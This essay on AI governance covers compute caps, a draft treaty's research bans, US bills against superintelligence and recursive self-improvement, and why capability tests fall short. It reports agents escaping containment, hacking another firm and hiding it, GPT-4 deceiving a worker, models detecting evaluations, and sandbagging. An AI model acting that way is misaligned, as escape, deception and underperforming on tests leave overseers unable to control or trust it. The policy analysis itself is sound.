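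*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also supports the defenders of a cap. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete. All these arguments suggest a cap would last longer than the fastest estimates imply. But nobody has observed AI research under a cap, and researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well within it.

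### Gains that the count misses

The draft's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, and fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model. These later stages can improve a model a lot with few operations. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On some tests, teaching models to reason step by step brought as big an improvement as the Transformer architecture had.

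*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of a model's main training phase. Anyone with a copy of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could therefore fine-tune it with fewer than 10²² operations and need no approval. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ operations, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The draft's separate cap of 10²³ operations on further training would stop only large changes to these models. The draft's articles on training also don't specify whether several small runs on the same model are counted together, as they are under the European law.

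Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that would need 10²⁶ operations in training might need only 10²⁴ with enough extra compute when the model is used (inference), though these figures are illustrative. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This would describe a model's abilities better than training compute alone, but an inspector could not calculate it before training, because users decide later how much inference compute to use.

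Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that existing controls might cover part of this problem. If dangerous results require a huge amount of computing, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. This is plausible for a model that is dangerous only with that much computing, but not for one that is dangerous in ordinary use, because a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few.

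In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, called the teacher. Regulators normally count only the compute used to train the small model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Distillation mostly helps a model catch up with its teacher, so under a worldwide cap, the best model available when the agreement began would roughly limit how capable distilled models could become. Each year of delay before the agreement would raise that limit.

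A cheat could also combine many small clusters. Sixty clusters of 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month if they worked together perfectly, and the chips would have cost about $30 million in 2025. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that share a task as a single cluster, but someone would have to notice it. Clusters in different places lose time exchanging updates over the internet, and the draft makes training across them harder by limiting the memory of an unmonitored cluster as well as its speed. Barnett warns that companies keep publishing ways to train with less communication, and suggests lowering the cluster limit or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

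### Moving the threshold

Defenders of compute limits reply that governments can lower them as methods improve. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, whereas members of the chemical weapons treaty took 22 years to amend their lists for the first time. But a new threshold set this way would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

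Lowering the limits also gets harder each time. If methods improve threefold a year and the cluster limit falls at the same rate, 16 chips become about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, but might struggle to find clusters below 100. Eventually the rule would cover home computers, and they think monitoring those would be wrong. This is why the draft also restricts research into better methods. If that restriction fails, the cap on training will fail too, within a few years on the faster estimates of how quickly methods improve.

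*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several other proposals with very different thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ operations, with a yearly meeting in Geneva to revise the figure, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. At threefold progress a year, it would take more than eight years to cover the gap between them. A lower threshold would last longer, but 16 H100s can perform 10²¹ operations in less than two days, so a limit at that level would affect a great deal of ordinary research. Tolga Bilge proposes that only a joint international laboratory be allowed to train models above 10²³ operations, and that nobody be allowed to go above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

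Scholefield and colleagues would use a threshold only to decide which projects need close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt the work if the risk was unacceptable. The exact threshold would matter less, because exceeding it would lead to an examination instead of a ban. But the auditors would have to judge whether a model was safe, and the UK's institute has said that current tests cannot certify that a model is safe.

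## Banning AI research by subject

A cap on training compute loses its effect as methods improve, so MIRI's draft agreement also restricts research. The biological, chemical, space and missile defence treaties did not. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it necessary.

They fear sudden gains as well as the steady ones that gradually weaken a compute cap. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate they assume. Another such discovery might come with little warning. Somebody might also find an approach to AI that needs so few chips that a cap on training runs would hardly affect it. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more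 than a few months.

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds of work:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- methods of training across scattered machines that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored sites, and methods designed to evade the compute limits
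- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chips are on the list partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. New manufacturing methods could also end the world's dependence on a few factories that inspectors can watch.

The article exempts research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The draft says governments should encourage this work.

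A new international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent "prohibited" research and could not help anyone fund, host, teach or publish it. The wording is broad so that a company cannot escape the ban by hiring a researcher in a second country to operate chips in a third.

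Article VIII leaves the division to decide which work belongs in which class. A scientist could not tell from the agreement whether a better training method would lead to an inspector's visit or a criminal charge. The division could also change the definitions later. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately, under the same 30-day rule that applies to the compute limits.

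### The earlier, broader wording

An earlier version, published online by If Anyone Builds It, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The table compares that version with the later draft.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable, or cheaper to develop, deploy or use | Only "significant" gains towards superintelligence or "dramatic" savings in compute |
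| Training outside large data centres | Any method for scattered machines or consumer hardware | Only methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that aim to evade the limits |
| Approaches other than machine learning | All research | Only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Chips | Advances in manufacturing and design | The same, but subject to the article's general test |
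| Specific applications | No exemption in the article | Exempt unless they advance general abilities |

The change exempts much harmless work. Under the earlier text, restricted research would have included finding a cheaper way to run an existing chatbot and studying old-fashioned logical reasoning programs.

However, whether the earlier text covered research depended mostly on its subject, which an official can often tell from the proposal. Under the later text, it depends on how large an effect the research would have, which may not be known until the work is finished. Purpose also becomes relevant again, since a method counts if its designers "specifically optimized" it to evade the limits.

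The narrower wording also lets small improvements add up. Suppose six teams each find a method that makes training 20% more efficient. If the methods work together, the gains multiply to almost threefold (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), a full year's progress at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. Thirteen such methods would give more than a tenfold gain. The division could count gains cumulatively, but then the twelfth team would break the rule with a gain no larger than the one the first team was allowed. Article VIII's drafters seem to see this danger, because their notes describe a ban on any research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which is much closer to the earlier text than to the article itself.

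### Four test cases

**A more efficient training method.** A university team finds a way to train language models with half the usual compute. The earlier text plainly restricts this. Under the later text, officials would have to decide whether a halving is dramatic. A halving equals about seven and a half months of progress at the threefold yearly rate, but the team has probably measured it only in small experiments, and the gain could shrink or grow in larger runs. The draft's list of approved methods adds a second safeguard. If the discovery was lawful, the team could publish it and developers could use it immediately in small, unmonitored runs, but they could not use it in a monitored run until the technical body added it to the list.

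Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, usually to make it safer, but their findings can also be used to improve models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) turned such findings into a training method. They built probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether a claim it has just made is false. They rewarded the model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, for retracting or correcting claims that the probes flagged. The system made 58% fewer false claims when the probes were running and the best of 32 attempted corrections was chosen each time. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors in the first place.

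The model's scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so the experiment is probably allowed under the later text's test of significance. But Prasad and colleagues present their method as a general way to train models on tasks whose answers are expensive to check. Grading each correction with the probes cost about one-ninetieth as much as using the source of the correct labels. If the method worked as well for scientific reasoning, it could fall under the ban. An official could reasonably class this work as controlled while leaving research that only reads a model's activity unrestricted.

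A hospital that uses approved methods to train a model to find tumours in scans is clearly exempt. A company that invents a way to make a general language model reason through difficult diagnoses is a harder case, because the same method might work for mathematics or programming. Officials could ask whether it works in other fields, but testing that would mean running the forbidden experiment. Without that test, they could badly misjudge how widely a method applies. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 in a paper mainly about machine translation, which looked like a specific application, but within a few years nearly all leading language models used it.

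**A training method for consumer hardware.** In 2023 academics published QLoRA, a method that let people fine-tune a model with 33 billion weights on a single gaming card. The earlier text would have restricted it by name. The later one probably would not, since its inventors wanted to make research affordable and nobody could build superintelligence on one gaming card. The argument for restricting such methods anyway is that people already own huge numbers of these cards, and a government cannot recall a published method once it becomes dangerous. The notes to Article VIII list research on consumer hardware for AI training as something the division might add later, but by then the most useful methods might already be public.

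The later text clearly settles only one of the four cases, the hospital's tumour model. The earlier text settles most of the others, but only by banning them.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

The agreement is supposed to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. But many alignment methods are also training methods, so the ban could obstruct the alignment research needed to lift it.

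*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly for safety, but it also made chatbots far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model with more than 100 times as many weights. An official applying Article VIII would have had good reason to prohibit the technique.

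The overlap also affects how researchers measure safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that scores on safety tests often rise simply because models become more capable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites the same problem, which a 2024 study named "safetywashing". A laboratory could therefore present a more capable model as safety progress and cite test scores as support.

Researchers are also trying to make the two fields overlap more. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) urges them to use interpretability findings to design better training algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers cannot make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. If so, even an advance purely in control would speed up AI development, because developers could trust their models with more of the work.

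Other evidence suggests that safety research does not always advance AI's abilities. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of AI agents that use software tools, concludes that safety and capability gains are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety reduced the agents' vulnerability to attack much more than general improvement would predict. Machine unlearning even suppresses a model's abilities in a dangerous field such as weapons biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current unlearning methods make models safer but sacrifice some beneficial uses. Bucknall and colleagues also think that research on verification, such as proving how much compute a training run used, is unlikely to advance AI's abilities.

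Alignment and capability research overlap most in work that changes how developers train models, and much less in work that tests models, removes abilities or checks compliance. A workable rule could leave the latter work unrestricted and control training research instead of prohibiting it. Alignment research could then continue, but inspectors would have to allow some capability research labelled as alignment research.

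*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) accepts that no clean line exists and suggests that a safety fund support only projects whose measured correlation with general capability stays below a set level. A numerical threshold would be easier to apply than the word "significantly", but it would rely on how test results have moved together in the past, which could not show what other researchers might later do with a new method.

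Even using an interpretability tool to make a model safer is controversial. In the online debate *goodfire and training on interpretability*, one side fears that training on a tool's readings eventually makes the tool unreliable, because a model can learn to produce the desired readings. Prasad and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, partly guarded against this by taking the readings for their rewards from the original model instead of the one in training. An official who judged such work would be taking sides in an unresolved scientific dispute.

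### Objections to the ban and the replies

Article VIII would forbid people to teach or publish some ideas, which is hard to reconcile with scientific freedom. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, admits that a general ban on research would run into the free-speech protections of the US Constitution. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. Judges sided with him and treated computer code as protected speech. The appeal court then withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, leaving the question unsettled.

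Scher replies that governments already restrict dangerous research, and can also discourage it by withdrawing money, as the United States did with some gain-of-function work in 2014. A better reply would be that governments could regulate experiments instead of ideas. A rule against running certain programs on large numbers of chips resembles a laboratory safety rule, and would be easier to defend in court than a rule against publishing an equation. But it would not stop people from spreading methods that others could test in secret.

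The second complaint is that the rule is too vague. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that penalties could include prison, but leaves open what research governments should ban. Scher also says that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Even what counts as a "method" is unclear, because better training data can improve a model as much as a better algorithm can. American microbiologists made the same complaint in 2025, when officials applied a loose definition of dangerous experiments to their grants.

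Under the draft, researchers could ask the division for a ruling. Scher would go further and make high-risk laboratories register their plans in advance. An honest researcher with an approved plan would then be safe from prosecution even if the results were surprising. Registration would make the rule fairer to researchers, but officials would still have to predict the results, and they would probably refuse doubtful projects to protect themselves.

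Critics can also object that this gives a few officials too much power. Every member would send a representative to the Research Controls division, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the council above it. Those two governments would decide what computer scientists everywhere may study, and they could use the rules to hold back competitors or critics. Scher warns that governments could misuse the methods for verifying a research ban to carry out political repression and suppress legitimate research.

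Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because between one and ten people might then control the first superintelligence with almost no public oversight. They also propose multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency. Their argument is serious for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does not show that the proposed body would behave well. The main restraint on that body is each superpower's veto over changes, which can also undermine safety, since a government that gained an advantage from a new method could let the emergency ban lapse after 30 days.

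### Three precedents

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing atomic weapons and producing their fuel became secret by default. The rule covers even ideas that private citizens work out without seeing government files, so lawyers call such information "born secret".

In March 1979 the government invoked the law, and a federal judge blocked a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the law was constitutional, and it is still in force.

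The law is a good precedent for a permanent office that decides which ideas are secret, because American officials have done that job for decades, but a poor one for stopping research, because government laboratories kept designing bombs throughout. Even when secrecy failed, a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium to build a bomb, whereas someone who reads about a new AI method could test it on rented chips the same day.

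**The Asilomar guidelines.** In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed to resume most of the work with safety measures that matched the risk. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the advice into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the next few years as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

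Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists will accept limits on their own work. It does show that, but the full pause lasted only about seven months, and the scientists wanted to make the research safe enough to continue. They could also contain a dangerous organism in a sealed laboratory, whereas a dangerous training method is information that anyone can copy. The guidelines also did not restrain the Soviet Union, which was then using genetic engineering to build weapons.

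**The Iran nuclear deal.** In his 2025 talk, Scher cites the 2015 deal for its inspections, but a less famous part, Section T, is closer to Article VIII. In it, Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. This research ban covered work that might leave no physical trace outside a computer. Section T also banned a type of neutron source that can start a nuclear explosion. Iran could use certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras only if a commission of the deal's members approved a non-nuclear purpose and inspectors monitored the work. Like the AI draft, the deal therefore prohibited some research and controlled other research.

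Negotiators could write such a short list because physicists had known for 70 years how to build a nuclear bomb, and simulating one has few civilian uses. Nobody knows which discoveries would lead to superintelligence, so Article VIII has to describe an outcome instead of naming activities, as Section T does.

Section T was also hard to check. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency, said its tools for this part of the deal were limited, because Iran had not promised to declare relevant activities or give inspectors access to them. Russia argued that the agency had no authority to check Section T. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its uranium limits the next year, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025. The deal collapsed over sanctions and uranium enrichment, so its failure is little evidence either way on whether a ban on computer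 modelling can last.

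## Banning AI by capability or by self-improvement

A law can also ban an AI system based on what it can do, regardless of how few operations its training took or what research produced it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill of this kind, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), on 23 September 2026. A British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

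### What the Sanders-Casar bill forbids

The bill bans building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A system could meet the first definition by being slightly better than people at just over half of all tasks, whereas superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than people at all of them.

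The first definition doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. Suppose a model beats the average adult in 70 of 100 fields but the best specialists in only 20. It would be illegal if "human" means the average adult and legal if it means the best specialists. When the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a similar problem in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He called the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and warned that authoritarians could exploit this.

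In practice the bill's ban on precursors matters more, because it applies before anyone has built superintelligence. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. It lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

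The first item on the list covers any system able to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research. The list also includes the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

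The words "possess" and "fund" extend the ban well beyond the companies that train models. A hospital that keeps a copy of a published model would possess it, and an investor in an AI company might be funding a model. But the precursor ban applies to systems, so a mathematician who published a better training method without building anything would probably not break it. A ban defined by research subject could cover that work.

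Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors' one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also describes a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer could therefore be guilty if it suspected that its next model would have a listed trait and trained the model anyway, even if it didn't want the trait.

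Separately, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the threshold at which extra European duties begin. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and its approval before releasing an advanced system to the public. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

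### Whether today's models can automate AI research

OpenAI has published some of the most direct evidence on how much of AI research its agents can automate. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models. Researchers probably give agents the tasks they expect them to manage, so the agents might do worse on a random sample of the company's work.

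These agents automate many research tasks but not the whole job, and the bill's phrase "the process" could mean either. If it means ordinary pieces of the work, the ban covers today's leading models and perhaps some much older coding assistants. If it means everything from the first idea to the finished model, the agents fall well short, according to OpenAI's figures. Schlangen prefers the first reading and notes that the sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". But American courts tend to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a prosecutor could not count on that reading.

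The evidence on "greatly accelerate" is also mixed. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic's research. According to Schlangen, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research and development explained most of the acceleration. If AI explains between half and all of the increase, the rate without it would be 1 to 1.5 times the earlier rate, so AI has made progress between a third faster and twice as fast. The full effect may be larger, since researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. But progress on well-specified tasks may overstate progress on research in general.

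Google DeepMind was more sceptical in its report that October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On 29 November, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, in repeated rounds. The October report deserves more weight than his remark because it relied on measurements.

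A company can automate most of its coding and hardly speed up. If AI does part of the work instantly, and people do the remaining share $h$ at their old pace, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{h}$$

If writing code took 30% of a project's time, automating all the coding would leave $h = 0.7$ and make the project only 1.4 times as fast. Researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and work out what the results mean.

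AI companies have suggested numbers for what the bill calls "greatly". In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, one test for the most serious level of self-improvement was a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's safety policy that year, since revised, set a threshold of two years of progress in one, compared with the average from 2018 to 2024. METR's estimate is close to a doubling and far from a fivefold speed-up, though it uses a different baseline. Congress could therefore make current models legal or illegal on this point by choosing the number.

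### The case for stopping early, and the objections

Sanders and Casar deliberately start the ban at a precursor to superintelligence. A law that applied only to superintelligence itself would give as little warning as the Outer Space Treaty gives of a weapon that can be deployed in one launch. It might also be impossible to enforce, since a system able to overpower humanity could stop officials from switching it off. A precursor is also easier to test for than the ability to disempower humanity, which nobody can test safely.

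Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. He cited an incident at OpenAI when he announced the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand of the company's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done.

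The incident is good evidence that the abilities worrying the sponsors are real. It also supports Schlangen's complaint that the bill would ban systems that companies already use, because these agents had hacked and deceived. Read literally, a ban on systems with the capacity to deceive humans would also cover GPT-4, an older model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, during a test, GPT-4 had told a hired worker it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots.

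Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes developers for what their systems could do, not for actual harm. Governments already treat developers of nerve agents this way, but nerve agents have hardly any peaceful use, whereas the capacity to speed up AI research is closely related to skills that AI developers sell, such as writing software and analysing data. Banning that capacity would therefore remove many useful products.

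The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific progress over mostly speculative risks, and would give China an advantage while doing "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks" (ITIF, 2026). The last claim is too strong, since a halt in the leading country would probably delay the most dangerous systems. But an American law can't bind Chinese laboratories. The bill would instruct officials to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not they had reached any.

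Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary and has long wanted a federal AI agency, but he objects to a permanent ban by one country, which only another act of Congress could undo. He prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only if they demonstrated "with high assurance" to a capable independent authority that they could control those systems. This requirement would give companies a reason to work on safety. For now it might still amount to a ban, because current tests cannot provide that assurance.

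In September 2026, the industry asked for less than the bill proposed. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some industry leaders were urging Congress to impose guardrails, and that President Trump's resistance to more oversight had put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology chief executives also urged the United Nations to act. Roll Call mentions calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development. But Casar said some people in the industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

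Some of the companies' employees went further and endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

### Narrower bans on self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. He thought it might win some Republican support. But when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the broader bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Unless Casar writes a new definition, the narrower ban would face the same dispute over "automate" and "greatly accelerate".

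Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, announced in late September, would focus more on autonomy. As Stan reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), it would ban recursive self-improvement. It would also ban models that rewrite their main goals, or their containment and shutdown controls, without a human decision. The second ban is clearer than anything in the Sanders-Casar list, because an investigator could check whether a person ordered a change to a shutdown control. Khanna's bill would also punish people who *knowingly* deploy an unauthorised system, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill covers recklessness.

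An international campaign has asked for similar limits. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system may cross. Its suggestions included a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. By early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement.

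| Proposal | What it would stop | What would allow the work to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence | Systems better than humans in most domains, or able to disempower humanity | A new act of Congress |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | A working department, clear rules and a charter |
| Casar's narrower bill | Recursive self-improvement | Better control, not yet defined |
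| Khanna's bill | Recursive self-improvement, and models that change their own goals or controls | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval |
| Red lines campaign | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation | Explicit human authorisation |
| Aguirre's wording | Systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy | Proof of control, accepted by an independent authority |

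The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to set up a joint committee on automated AI research. That would delay the decision about where to draw the line, but legislators might at least learn what companies can already automate.

### How much of the work people must do

A laboratory can move in small steps from using AI as a tool to running a system that improves itself. A researcher might start by asking a model to fix a bug, then hand over a two-hour experiment and check the result. Later she hands over a week of experiments and reads a summary, and eventually AI agents propose the experiments and she picks one. The last step is a system that designs, trains and tests its successor with nobody involved. People make fewer and fewer of the decisions along the way, but the chips and programs look much the same throughout.

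The simplest rule would require a person to approve each round of improvement. This would stop an AI system from improving itself against its developer's wishes, but it would do little about a developer who wants the improvement and approves every proposal without careful review. The red lines campaign's wording comes close to this rule, but a company that deliberately sets its models to work on their successors has already given its authorisation.

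A stronger rule would require people to do a minimum share of the work. By the formula above, AI could make research at most five times as fast if people had to do a fifth of the work at their old pace, and at most twice as fast if they had to do half. Legislators could choose the largest speedup they would accept and calculate the minimum share from it.

Measuring the share would be much harder:

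- **Lines of code** would make Google DeepMind look mostly automated, although it reported no significant speed-up.
- **Hours worked** would make people's share look too large, because an agent may finish a day's work in minutes.
- **Changes that a person steered** would give Google DeepMind its 88%, but a brief correction would count as much as a week of thought.
- **The time each task would have taken a person without AI** fits the formula best. OpenAI already groups tasks in roughly this way, but inspectors would have to trust or repeat the company's estimates.

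Even the best of these measures would not give a strict limit, because AI also speeds up the work people still do themselves. A regulator could instead limit the pace of progress, which METR tried to measure. But measuring it requires comparing successive models over many months, and by then the faster research has already produced those models.

Khanna's bill would partly avoid the need for the measurement. A federal agency would license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it. An outsider could then intervene between one generation of models and the next, no matter who or what had done the research. But developers make many of their gains between large training runs, by testing new methods in small experiments. Auditors would have to follow those experiments too, and understand them nearly as well as the researchers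 do.

### What a test can prove about a model

Laws that ban AI by capability depend on tests, and developers can fully test a model only after training it. They can predict fairly well how accurately a larger model will guess the next word in a text, but much less well which new abilities it will have. A company might therefore train a model it expected to be legal, then learn from tests that it already possesses a banned system.

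Testing during training reduces this risk. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in a model's effective training compute, a measure that also accounts for better training methods. A law could require developers to test more often and to stop well short of the forbidden level. But a model can gain an important ability between tests, or after training ends, when engineers give it new tools.

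A test result is also only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may fail to design a better training method only because the testers prompted it badly, allowed too little time or withheld a useful tool. Davidson and colleagues found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that most of the techniques they studied for improving already trained models raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A model that passed a legal test in January could therefore become illegal in June because somebody found a better way to use it, even though its weights had not changed.

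The sponsors' summary addresses hidden ability by counting a system as superintelligent if someone can "easily" modify it to reach the forbidden level. This closes a loophole, since a developer could otherwise train a model to refuse research tasks and then claim the model lacked the ability. But officials would have to predict the effect of every easy modification, including those nobody has tried.

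Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models records of tests and of ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on the model's safety tests, recorded more signs that the model knew when it was being tested.

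Developers could also cheat. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that models instructed to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge could still perform normally on other subjects. A company whose managers risk 20 years in prison would have a strong reason to try this, or to avoid looking hard for a forbidden ability. Independent testers with full access to the weights could retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, but they could not be certain that they had found them all.

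Missile tests also show only the minimum that a missile can do, a complaint Russia made about American interceptors in the 1990s. But engineers need flight tests to find out whether a missile works, and other countries can track those flights by radar, which is why Gerard Smith said that development began at the field test. A government that hides an ability by not testing it also gives up some of that ability's military value. By contrast, an AI model acquires its abilities inside a data centre, and its developer can use them to develop the next model without running any test that outsiders would notice.

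## Checking compliance with limits on AI research

A developer can keep a finished model inside its own data centre, so inspectors would need other evidence of the research behind it. They could count chips, measure electricity use, examine code and the jobs run on the chips, and question staff. If they get access to a new model, they can also test it for abilities that lawful research doesn't explain.

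How much inspectors can see depends on whether the owner has declared the site. At a declared site, the owner cooperates, at least outwardly, and inspectors have to establish that the declared work is lawful and that nothing else is running. Inspectors have to find a covert project before they can check it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and point out that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will look for that part.

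### Finding hidden chips

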